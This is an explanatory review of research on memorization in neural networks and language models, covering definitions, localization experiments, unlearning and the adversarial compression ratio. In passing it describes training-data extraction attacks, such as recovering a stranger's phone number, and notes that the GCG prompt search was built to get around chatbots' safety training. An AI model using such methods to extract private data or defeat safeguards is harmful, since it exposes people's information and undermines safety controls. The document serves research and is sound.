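# Zachary Lipton's research on memorization in neural networks and language models

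## What does it mean for a neural network to memorize?

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has co-written several papers on memorization in neural networks. Memorization is, roughly, what a trained model has kept of particular training examples, as opposed to patterns that many examples share. One of his papers, from 2023, is about where memorized examples are stored in an image classifier. Another, from 2024, proposes counting a text as memorized by a language model if a shorter prompt makes the model produce it. Researchers still disagree about the exact meaning of the word. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen reviewed 120 papers for *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which they later extended to cover work from 2025, and found no universally accepted definition.

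Lipton is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Machine Learning at Carnegie Mellon and directs a lab there, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page *Zachary Lipton*. He is also chief technology officer and chief scientist of Abridge, a company whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Abridge (2023) announced his arrival in February of that year. The four memorization papers discussed here list only his Carnegie Mellon affiliation, and he is not first author of any. Pratyush Maini and J. Zico Kolter, also at Carnegie Mellon, are on all four, and Maini is listed first on three. Avi Schwarzschild and Zhili Feng, from the same university, co-wrote the two 2024 papers.

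### Networks, tokens and prompts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation runs in layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs using its own weights and passes the results on. A neuron is one unit of a layer and produces one of those results. Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) count a whole channel of such a network (everything that one filter outputs) as a neuron. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished network contains no separate copy of the training set, so whatever it has kept of an example has to be in the weights.

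A classifier outputs a label from a fixed list, while a language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate a reply to a prompt (the input text), a program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one output and a tester can check whether that output matches a given text.

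Greedy decoding is convenient, but it can mislead about how likely a passage is. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the first token of a passage has a probability of 99%, and each of the next 49 is the most likely option with a probability of only 1%. Greedy decoding would produce the passage every time, while random sampling from the same model would produce it about once in 10<sup>98</sup> attempts.

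### Memorizing a label

Suppose a training set for an image classifier contains a photo of a cat with the label "truck". Nothing in the other photos would lead a network to that answer. If the trained network still outputs "truck" for this photo, it has memorized the label.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this intuition into a definition, now known as leave-one-out memorization. Train the network many times with the example and many times without it, and compare how often it gives the example's label:

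$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ the training set, $x_i$ the photo, $y_i$ its label and $h$ a trained network; $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that photo. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights. Suppose networks trained with the cat photo output "truck" 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 1% of the time. The score is then 0.97. For an ordinary cat photo labeled "cat", the figures might be 99% with the photo and 97% without it, a score of 0.02. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. The score describes a training procedure and a dataset, not any single trained network.

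Feldman set out to explain why neural networks memorize at all, since textbooks treat memorization as the opposite of learning. Many kinds of image appear only once in a training set. Some of these single examples represent a small group that will appear again after training, so memorizing them helps. Others are flukes or errors. No algorithm can tell the two apart from one example, so it has to memorize both to benefit from the useful ones. In Feldman's worked example, with 50,000 samples from a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by roughly seven percentage points.

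Applying this definition directly takes too much computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated that scoring every example in a set of 50,000 with tolerable precision would take millions of training runs. They instead trained networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and used the same networks to score every example by comparing those trained with it to those trained without it. This still took 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. About 32% of its training images scored 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang looked through the high-scoring images, they found a mixture of atypical pictures and labeling errors.

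A method that takes less computation is to mislabel some training examples on purpose. In their standard setup, Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave a randomly chosen wrong label to 10% of the training images and left the rest, the clean examples, unchanged. A network can't infer a random wrong label from patterns in the other examples, so the second term of Feldman's formula is close to zero and doesn't need to be measured. Researchers therefore need to train only one network, and if it outputs the wrong label they assigned to an example, it has memorized that example.

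Mislabeled examples are useful for detecting memorization but less good as a stand-in for the memorization that occurs naturally. A network may also have to memorize a correctly labeled photo of an unusual truck, which does not behave like a photo of a cat labeled "truck". In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found that when training continues on fresh data, networks forget mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. A result about mislabeled examples therefore needs a separate check before it is applied to rare but correctly labeled ones.

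### Reproducing a text

For language models, memorization usually means instead that the model can output a passage from its training data. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues set out three existing definitions before offering their own in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), the later of the two papers central to this subject.

A text is *discoverably memorized* if its opening makes the model produce the rest exactly. Checking for this is the completion test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, illustrate it with a training text that reads "My phone number is 555-6789". Feed the model the first four words, and if greedy decoding returns the number, the text passes. (Confusingly, they call such a text "extractable", a term that later authors use for a different definition.)

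Carlini and colleagues gave models the openings of passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public training set, and tested whether they could reproduce the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. A model with six billion weights completed 33% of the passages after an opening of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. The sample deliberately over-represented text with many copies in the Pile. For the Pile as a whole, they estimated that at least 1% was memorized.

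A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorized it. GPT-2 XL, trained on a different collection of web text, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A Pile-trained model of similar size completed 40%. The gap between these rates is much better evidence of memorization than the 40% alone.

A text is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training data can find any prompt that makes the model output it. The completion test, by contrast, requires the tester to have the training text. A thief looking for a stranger's phone number can't prompt the model with the opening of the page it appeared on, because he doesn't have the page. Carlini and colleagues report that an early attack of this kind on GPT-2 found only 600 memorized examples in 40 gigabytes of training data. Satvaty and colleagues describe a later,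 more successful attack in which researchers prompted several models with millions of five-token snippets from Wikipedia, then searched the training data for the outputs. Between 0.1% and 1% of the outputs were memorized text.

*Counterfactual memorization* carries Feldman's with-and-without comparison over to text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as average performance on a text when it was in the training data, minus average performance when it was not:

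$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the text, $S$ is a random portion of the training data, and $A(S)$ is the model trained on it. $M$ measures performance; Zhang and colleagues used the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was included for roughly 100 models and left out for 300. A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on it by 28 percentage points. A boilerplate notice about stock options scored 0.04 because the training data held so many near-copies that removing one hardly changed accuracy.

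The definitions come apart on a famous line. Take the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

- **Discoverable:** almost certainly yes. Given the first few words, a capable model will supply the rest. But the line is short, and researchers mostly run the test with 50 tokens of opening and 50 of continuation, so in its usual form the test could not even include it.
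- **Extractable:** yes. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found a prompt that makes Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, output the line. For that matter, "repeat after me" followed by the line would satisfy the letter of the definition.
- **Counterfactual:** very probably no. Delete one web page with the quotation and a great many others remain, so performance barely moves and the score stays near zero.

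The low counterfactual score means that no single document is responsible for the line being in the model, not that the model lacks it. For well-known text, the questions of what a model can output and what a particular document contributed may have opposite answers.

### Training on a text, and removing it again

Memorization is different from membership, which means that a text was in the training set. A model cannot memorize something it never encountered in any form, so memorization implies membership, at least of a near-copy. But a model can train on a passage without memorizing it, because one passage, perhaps among billions, shifts the weights only a little and often leaves nothing that anyone can extract. Cooper and colleagues add that a model may have encoded a sequence that no known prompt reliably brings out. Failure to extract a text therefore does not show that the developer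 left it out of training.

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that the distinction between memorizing a text and merely training on it matters for fairness as well as measurement. They compare a comedian who steals someone else's jokes with a beginner who studies recordings of the greats and does nothing wrong. It is also hard for an outsider to establish whether a text was in the training data. Language models typically go through their trillions of training tokens just once, so any one text leaves only a faint trace, and the developer, who could check the records, may have reasons not to.

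Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the example of a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. Retraining from scratch without the article would certainly work, but it is extremely expensive for a large model, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing weights that have the same effect with less computation. This standard is hard to meet because a model that declines to answer may still hold the information, and one that fails on a question in its original wording may still answer a paraphrase. Like Feldman's definition, the standard relies on a comparison with a model trained without the data.

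### The four papers

Lipton and his co-authors came to language models by way of image classifiers. In order:

- **Second-split forgetting (2022):** Maini and colleagues recorded how soon a network loses each example once training moves on to new data.
- **Localization (2023):** Maini and colleagues looked for the layers and neurons that memorized examples depend on.
- **TOFU (January 2024):** Maini and colleagues built a benchmark for unlearning out of invented authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models.
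- **Adversarial compression (April 2024):** Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed to judge memorization by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits a text.

The papers on localization and compression use the word "memorization" for different phenomena. In the localization experiments, a classifier memorizes a link between an image and a label, often a wrong one, and outputs only one of ten labels, never the image. In the compression experiments, a language model memorizes a whole passage, token by token. The passage is usually uncorrupted text that the model may have seen thousands of times. The methods also differ, since Maini and colleagues intervened on parts of the network, while Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for prompts and measured their length. Finding the neurons that a mislabeled image depends on therefore doesn't show how short a prompt can make a language model reproduce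 a quotation.

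## Where in a network are memorized examples stored?

Before 2023 the usual answer was the last few layers, and two papers on image classifiers supported it. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how deep into a network an image has to go before its final label emerges. At each layer, they compared the output for the image with the outputs for the training images, and took a vote among the labels of the 30 most similar. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which onward every vote matches the network's final answer. Typical images had a small prediction depth, while mislabeled or confusing ones often reached their final label only near the end. They concluded that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize".

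In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) shuffled many of the training labels and measured how tightly each layer grouped images that shared a label. Even after the network had memorized the shuffled labels, its early layers still grouped images by what they showed. Groups that matched the shuffled labels appeared abruptly in the final layers. Resetting the weights of late layers to their values from earlier in training made the network do well on new images again.

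Most of this evidence comes from reading the layers' outputs, which shows where a wrong label becomes visible. The weights responsible for it could be elsewhere, since each layer takes the earlier layers' outputs as input and small early changes can add up. Maini and colleagues therefore spent most of their 2023 paper changing the weights and checking which training labels the network still predicted.

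The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and the much larger ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles in ten classes), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers in street photos). A random tenth of the training images had wrong labels. Training lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training set.

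### Testing one layer at a time

The first experiment, gradient accounting, examines the gradient during training, which is the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the error fastest. Maini and colleagues computed it separately for the clean and the mislabeled images and compared the size, or norm, of the two gradients in each layer. The mislabeled images were a tenth of the data but contributed about as much gradient norm as all the clean images together throughout the network, and no layer received markedly more from them than from the clean images. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30, when the network was learning the wrong labels.

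This is weak evidence about storage. A gradient gives one update to the weights, and later updates can cancel it. Some of the imbalance is also expected, because images the network already classifies correctly produce small gradients. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, later tested how reliable such methods are by forcing language models to memorize wrong labels in two known layers out of twelve. A gradient-based measure ranked one of those two layers first only a little over 60% of the time. Retraining or swapping layers found them almost every time, although the test suited those methods particularly well.

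Layer rewinding is a more direct test. Maini and colleagues saved the weights after every epoch, then returned a single layer of the finished network to an earlier state. Until epoch 30, the network gave fewer than 20% of the mislabeled images their assigned labels. If the last layer held those labels, returning it to a state from before epoch 30 should have erased most of them, but it had little effect. The layers that did matter varied with the network and the data. In ResNet-50, they were in the third block for CIFAR-10 and the fourth for MNIST. Stephenson and colleagues had got a different result from rewinding, but they used other networks, a dataset of 100 classes and up to 1,000 epochs of training, so both findings may be right.

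In the rewinding experiments, the layers that mattered for mislabeled images also mattered for clean ones, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that the network needs that layer for all images. The results are also harder to interpret because layers learn at different speeds.

Maini and colleagues tried to get around this by retraining. They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and trained the reset layer on clean images only. If the network then outputs "truck" again for the mislabeled cat photo, the information must be in the other layers, because the reset layer was retrained without that photo. The reset layer is then redundant for memorizing it. If the network outputs "cat" instead, the test is inconclusive, because many settings of the layer's weights fit the clean images equally well, and retraining may have reached one that doesn't work with what the other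 layers hold. When they retrained one layer of the MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabeled images climbed above 70% and then ended below 10%, which shows that training had passed through a setting that restored most of the wrong labels.

For most layers, including the last few, retraining on clean images brought accuracy on the mislabeled ones back to nearly 100%. That is good evidence against the older view, at least for these networks. Maini and colleagues also describe layers 4 and 5 of ResNet-9 as important for memorization, but by their own reasoning a failed retraining can't show that. The experiment also tests only one layer at a time. If two layers each held enough to produce the wrong label, both would count as redundant, so the experiment can't distinguish memorization spread thinly over the whole network from memorization duplicated in a few places.

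### Removing neurons

Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons. They took 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled CIFAR-10 images and, for each one, switched off neurons in ResNet-9 until the prediction changed. The search is greedy, meaning that at each step it takes whichever neuron looks best at that moment:

$$k^{*}=\arg\max_{k}\big[\nabla_{w}\,(E_{\text{image}}-E_{\text{average}})\big]_{k}$$

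$k$ runs over the neurons in all layers, $w$ denotes the weights, and the subscript outside the brackets marks the part of the gradient for neuron $k$. $E_{\text{image}}$ is the error on the chosen image, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the average error on the training data, which they estimated from a random batch. They used the formula to find a neuron that matters a lot for this image and little for the others. They also averaged the network's predictions over five copies of the image with random noise added. Tiny, meaningless changes can flip a classifier's output, and without this averaging the search might rely on them.

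Flipping a prediction required removing 5.1 neurons on average for mislabeled images and 15.7 for clean ones. For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, removing fewer than ten was enough. Removing the neurons for mislabeled images also did less harm to predictions on the rest of the training set than removing those for clean images. For both kinds of image, the neurons were scattered over several layers, mostly the same ones.

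Maini and colleagues' conclusion that memorization is often confined to around five neurons seems too strong. Their search counts how many neurons one must remove from a network to change a prediction, not how many the network uses to produce it. A cat mislabeled "truck" still looks like a cat, so slightly weakening the "truck" prediction can change it to "cat". A correctly labeled cat has no such competing label, so one would expect its prediction to survive the removal of more neurons, even if the network used equally many for both.

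The difference is useful in any case, since an image whose prediction flips easily is probably mislabeled. The neuron count detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.89. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random mislabeled example above a random clean one; guessing gives 0.5.) Learning time, which is how late in training the network learns an example, reached 0.87, and second-split forgetting reached 0.93.

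Maini and colleagues describe second-split forgetting in their 2022 paper. They split the training data in half, train a network on the first half until it gets every example right, then continue training on the second half alone. An example's score is the epoch after which the network never again predicts its training label. They report an AUC of 0.94. In a set of film reviews, the ten sentences that a language model had forgotten by the third epoch were all mislabeled, including "Lacks depth", which was labeled positive.

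Neurons may also be the wrong unit to search for. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, worked with directions, which are combined changes to many weights. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, again with a tenth of the labels wrong, and ranked the directions in each layer by how strongly the network's outputs respond to them. Directions that help with many images should rank above those that help with a single memorized image. When they kept only the top directions in the first layer, the network did better on clean images than on the wrong labels, and it gave mislabeled images their true labels far more often than chance.

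Bernstein and colleagues also trained networks to memorize images of pure noise with arbitrary labels. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real photos and less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, and no cutoff separated them. The layer therefore does matter, and memorized and general information are hardest to separate in the last one. In a late convolutional layer, the method separated wrong labels well only when they computed the ranking from clean images, which requires knowing which labels are wrong. The method also cannot remove one chosen example.

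### Deciding where memorized examples go

All the experiments so far look for memorized examples in a finished network. Maini and colleagues also tried to control where a network puts them. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Their version, example-tied dropout, works as follows:

1. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons stays on for every image.
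2. Each training image gets its own small subset of the remaining neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that image.
3. Training proceeds as usual. Patterns that help with many images can build up in the shared neurons, while a wrong label, which helps with only one, can settle in that image's own neurons.
4. After training, all the image-specific neurons go off for good.

The table gives accuracy in ResNet-9 before and after the last step.

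| Dataset | Mislabeled training images | Clean training images | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the mislabeled images falls well below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the network now gives many of them their true labels. Networks with standard dropout or with most of their connections removed still fit more than 99% of the wrong labels, so the effect doesn't come simply from using fewer neurons. With more shared neurons, the network still classifies more of the clean images correctly, but it also keeps more of the wrong labels. The rise in test accuracy is relative to the same network with its image-specific neurons on, not to a network trained in the ordinary way.

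The nine points of clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 amount to roughly 4,000 photos, most of which, according to Maini and colleagues, were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset. Feldman argued that a network has to memorize unusual photos to do well. Example-tied dropout removes this useful memorization along with the memorized errors. On this dataset, with 10% wrong labels added, the benefit outweighed the loss, but it might not on clean data.

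Maini and colleagues also tested whether networks store unusual but correctly labeled examples in the same way as wrong labels. They left all labels unchanged and picked out images that networks tend to get wrong unless trained on them, which approximates leave-one-out memorization. The gradient and rewinding results were similar to those for wrong labels, but in the retraining experiment every layer was redundant. They infer that memorization of atypical examples is even more dispersed. They report no neuron search for these images, so the figure of about five neurons applies only to wrong labels.

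### Language models

Dankers and Titov came closest to repeating the layer experiments on text. They trained four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 15% of the labels wrong. Changing any one layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In the two tasks they describe in most detail, undoing all of it required changing seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered more overall, though later ones played a larger part in tasks where the model did well on new examples. As the mislabeled texts passed through the network, they drifted gradually from their true class to the wrong one, starting in the first layers. This could explain why Baldock and colleagues saw wrong labels emerge late even if much of the memorization happens earlier.

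In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) applied the greedy search to memorized passages instead of labels. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, and removed single weights instead of channels. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, the share of test passages that it could complete fell from 53% to 4%, but its perplexity on other text rose from 22 to 32. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their own method, which learns which weights to remove while protecting performance on other text, left 9% of the passages and raised perplexity only to 23. Much of the increase in perplexity under the greedy search therefore came from the search method.

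Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how training on a passage changes each weight in Pythia. The effects were spread over the whole model but were strongest in the lower layers, whereas the 2021 papers pointed to the upper layers. In the version with a billion weights, setting about one in 50,000 of the internal weights to zero stopped the model from completing any of the 64 memorized passages in their sample. Its error on other text changed only modestly.

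Those weights may not contain the passages. Eichin and colleagues also found that zeroing one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) in the first layer of this model left only six of the 64 passages intact. One head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated texts, and more likely helps the model recite any of them. The test is also strict, since a single wrong token out of 32 counts as a failure. No single head had this effect in the models they tested with 1.4 billion weights or more.

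Controlling where a network stores memorized examples has proved harder with text than with image labels. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia with example-tied dropout. The models memorized none of the planted sequences, but they also hardly learned the language, and their perplexity stayed above 500 throughout training, compared with about 57 for an ordinary model.

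Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) offer an explanation in *Memorization Sinks*, a follow-up without Lipton. They trained models on short children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a comparison run, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. Existing methods for locating and deleting memorized content harmed the model less when removing the random strings than when removing the natural stories. A model can reuse its general knowledge of English to memorize an English story, so deleting the story damages that knowledge. A random string, like a random wrong label, is mostly unrelated to anything else the model has learned.

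Strict separation during training didn't work either. When Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only one set of neurons and all other text only another, the model learned less from the repeated stories, and the two sets still came to depend on each other. Their solution is closer to example-tied dropout. Every text updates the shared neurons, which make up 70% of those in the relevant layers. The rest form a pool, and each text's identifier switches on the same part of the pool every time the text appears. Between repetitions, other texts tend to overwrite a repeated story's details in the shared neurons, but they disturb its part of the pool less. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

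Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, using ordinary web text plus repeated stories. A normally trained model has a much lower error on the repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the pool closed at least half of that gap, and the models did at least as well on new stories as models that had seen each story once. They did not test whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories. The method relies on every copy of a text having the same identifier. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong but not when half were, and real training data is full of near-copies that nobody has matched up. Because the separation has to happen during training, the method can't help with models that already exist.

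## Does a short prompt show that a language model has memorized a text?

People outside a company usually care more about whether its model has memorized a text than about where the model stores it. Schwarzschild and colleagues thought that existing tests were bad at determining this. They call the completion test too "permissive", meaning lenient to the model's owner. It tries only the opening of the text as a prompt, so it doesn't count the text as memorized if the model ranks the true continuation second. An owner can also alter the model or its chat software slightly so that it no longer completes a text it has memorized. Under the extractable definition, any text can count as memorized, because the prompt can include the text and ask the model to repeat it. The counterfactual definition requires training many models.

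Under their own definition, a text counts as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it exactly. This rules out a "Repeat after me" prompt, which contains the whole text and is therefore longer. They argue that if a few tokens can make the model produce many, the text must be stored somehow in the weights.

### The ratio and the search

The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text $y$ for a model $M$ is the text's length divided by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it:

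$$\operatorname{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|},\qquad x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}|x|\ \text{ such that }\ M(x)=y$$

The bars denote length in tokens, and $M(x)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$ under greedy decoding. A text from the training data counts as memorized if its ratio is above a threshold $\tau(y)$. The threshold can depend on the text, but Schwarzschild and colleagues use 1 for every text in their main experiments. Satvaty and colleagues compare the idea to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

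The definition covers only texts from the training data. But an outsider who can't check the developer's records has to treat a high ratio as evidence that the model saw the text, so it matters how often unseen texts also have high ratios. Some clearly do, since a chat model can answer "count from 1 to 1000" with thousands of tokens that it didn't need to memorize as a passage. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat such cases as a gray area and set them aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

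Nobody can find the shortest prompt by trying them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about six quintillion prompts of four tokens. The authors' search procedure, MiniPrompt, estimates it as follows:

1. Start with five random tokens.
2. Improve them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Kolter had earlier developed with other researchers to get around chatbots' safety training. At each step, GCG uses gradients to pick promising replacements for each token, tries a batch of single replacements and keeps the one that makes the target text most probable. It gets 200 steps at first, and more for longer prompts.
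3. If the prompt elicits the text exactly, start afresh with one token fewer. If it doesn't, start afresh with five more.
4. Stop on reaching a length that has already failed, or one no shorter than a prompt that has already worked.

One example is "To be or not to be, that is the question", which is 12 tokens long including the full stop. MiniPrompt found the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!", which gives a ratio of 12/4 = 3. By the rules above, the search must have succeeded with five tokens and then four, and failed with three. It stopped there because the next length, eight, was longer than a prompt that already worked. Another sentence, 26 tokens long, needed a 45-token prompt, so its ratio is 0.58 and it doesn't count as memorized.

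MiniPrompt can easily miss a shorter prompt. If it had failed at five tokens on the Shakespeare line, it would have jumped to ten and could never have come back below six. The estimated ratio can therefore be too low but not too high, provided that the prompt it returns really works. A ratio above 1 shows that the model can output the text from a prompt shorter than the text itself, but a ratio below 1 may only mean that the search missed such a prompt.

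### Checks on Pythia

There is no list of texts that a model has truly memorized, so Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't measure their test's accuracy directly. Instead, they ran sanity checks on the open Pythia models. The table gives their results for the version with 1.4 billion weights.

| Texts | Average ratio | Ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotes | 1.17 | 47% |
| ChatGPT paraphrases of those quotes | 0.68 | 11% |
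| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press sentences, November 2023 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random strings of 3 to 17 tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

Larger models memorized more of the quotes. The share memorized rose from 15% with 410 million weights to 47% with 1.4 billion, 55% with 6.9 billion and 56% with 12 billion. The average ratio rose from 0.63 to 1.56. Carlini and others also found that larger models memorize more, using the completion test.

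They also replaced GCG with random search, in case GCG worked better on some kinds of text than others. The ranking of the natural texts stayed the same, but the share above 1 fell to 35% for quotes and to zero for Wikipedia sentences. The figures therefore depend on how good the search is, and a better method than GCG might raise them, possibly for the news sentences too.

Pythia's training data predates the news sentences and doesn't contain the random strings, so Schwarzschild and colleagues write that they "never observe compression of non-training data" and suggest that the method is robust against false positives. Their paraphrase experiment makes this hard to accept. They had ChatGPT reword the 100 quotes. Far fewer of the rewordings passed than the originals, so they concluded that the test measures exact memorization. But 11% of the rewordings did pass, nearly a quarter of the rate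 for the originals, and these are false positives if they were not in the training data.

The 11% is not a reliable false-positive rate either, because some paraphrases may have stayed very close to the original or matched a variant already on the web. Others may have been easy to produce because the model had memorized the original and the prompt only had to indicate the changed words. Distinguishing these explanations would require searching the training data for each paraphrase that passed, and the paper reports no such search.

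The Wikipedia result is similarly ambiguous. One of the sentences that passed is "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Schwarzschild and colleagues explain that such sentences appear many times on the internet. But this sentence also reads like a template, and a model that had learned the template from sentences about other buildings might need only the name and the city to produce it.

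### How many texts could have a short prompt?

The random strings look like the strictest check, but they could hardly have failed it. (The following calculation is not from the paper or its critics.) Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces at most one output of a given length. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^n$ strings of length $n$, and the number of shorter prompts is

$$1+V+V^2+\dots+V^{n-1}=\frac{V^n-1}{V-1}<\frac{V^n}{V-1}$$

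Fewer than one string in $V-1$ can have a prompt shorter than itself. For $V$ = 50,000, that is fewer than one in 49,999, and the chance that at least one of 100 random strings passes is below 0.2%. This is true of any model, including an untrained one with random weights. Testing random strings can therefore reveal a bug in the code, but it gives no evidence about false positives on ordinary language.

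Ordinary language is different because it is predictable. A token chosen freely from 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits of information, so four prompt tokens can carry about 62. If a model finds an unseen 20-token sentence fairly predictable, at an average of 3 bits per token, the whole sentence holds about 60 bits. The model can give such a high probability to at most 2<sup>60</sup> sentences, roughly 10<sup>18</sup>, and there are about five times as many four-token prompts. Each of those sentences could therefore have its own four-token prompt and a ratio of 5. Even at 5 bits per token, seven prompt tokens would be enough, for a ratio of almost 3.

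This doesn't show that such prompts exist, because many prompts lead to the same output and a model doesn't map prompts to sentences in the most efficient way. The result for the news sentences suggests that, for Pythia, short prompts are at least hard to find. But that difficulty comes from the limits of the model and the search, not from the definition, so it may lessen as models get better at predicting text and researchers get better at searching for prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues partly acknowledge this in an appendix, where they write that the compression method must not be generally useful, or it will tend to pick out ordinary language instead of memorized text.

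### A remark the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. They used the Gretzky line about missed shots and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, to the effect that you may think about the worst outcome but then have to do something about it. The Gretzky line is 17 tokens long and took a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. Brunson's remark is 23 tokens long and took a 22-token prompt, a ratio of 1.05, which is also above 1.

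Cooper and colleagues did not apply the definition exactly as written. The released code accepts a prompt if, given the true preceding tokens, each token of the text is the model's most probable next one. In theory this is the same as greedy decoding, but in practice the two calculations differ by tiny rounding errors. Because the search stops at the first success, its prompts often work by a very small margin, and one changed token can alter the rest of the output. In 11 of their 16 runs, the code marked a prompt as successful although greedy decoding didn't reproduce the text. The code generated and logged the output each time but didn't compare it to the target. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the published figures contain this error, since they have not seen the underlying results. Anyone using MiniPrompt should still generate the text and compare it to the target before trusting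 a ratio.

They therefore switched to a looser rule, under which a prompt succeeds if the tokens of the text have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. Under this rule, random sampling might produce the whole 23-token remark as little as about 9% of the time, and greedy decoding might still miss it. Brunson's remark passed this looser test by a single token.

The prompt also contains much of the remark, including "allowed", "worst", "think", "go do" and "possible scenario", so the model had to rearrange and fill in words more than recall them. The definition allows this, and the Shakespeare prompt also contains "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each word it shares with the text, but they have not tested this. A total penalty of more than one token would bring the ratio for Brunson's remark below 1. The Gretzky prompt shares no words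 with its target, so its ratio would not change, and the Shakespeare line would pass even if the penalty doubled the length of its prompt.

We can't tell from a single remark how common false positives are, but it does show that a sentence the model never saw can get a ratio above 1, at least under the relaxed rule. The original checks also covered little. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran them only on Pythia, although they drew conclusions about Llama 2 and another model too. News sentences are also a poor comparison for short, general sayings because they tend to be full of names and specific details.

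### Matched comparisons

Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and requiring a memorized text to be easier to elicit than those. In a matched comparison, the known or suspected training texts and the unseen ones (the controls) come from the same kind of source, have the same length and format, and are tested with the same model, search and rule for success. Anything other than memorization that makes texts easy to elicit should then help both groups equally.

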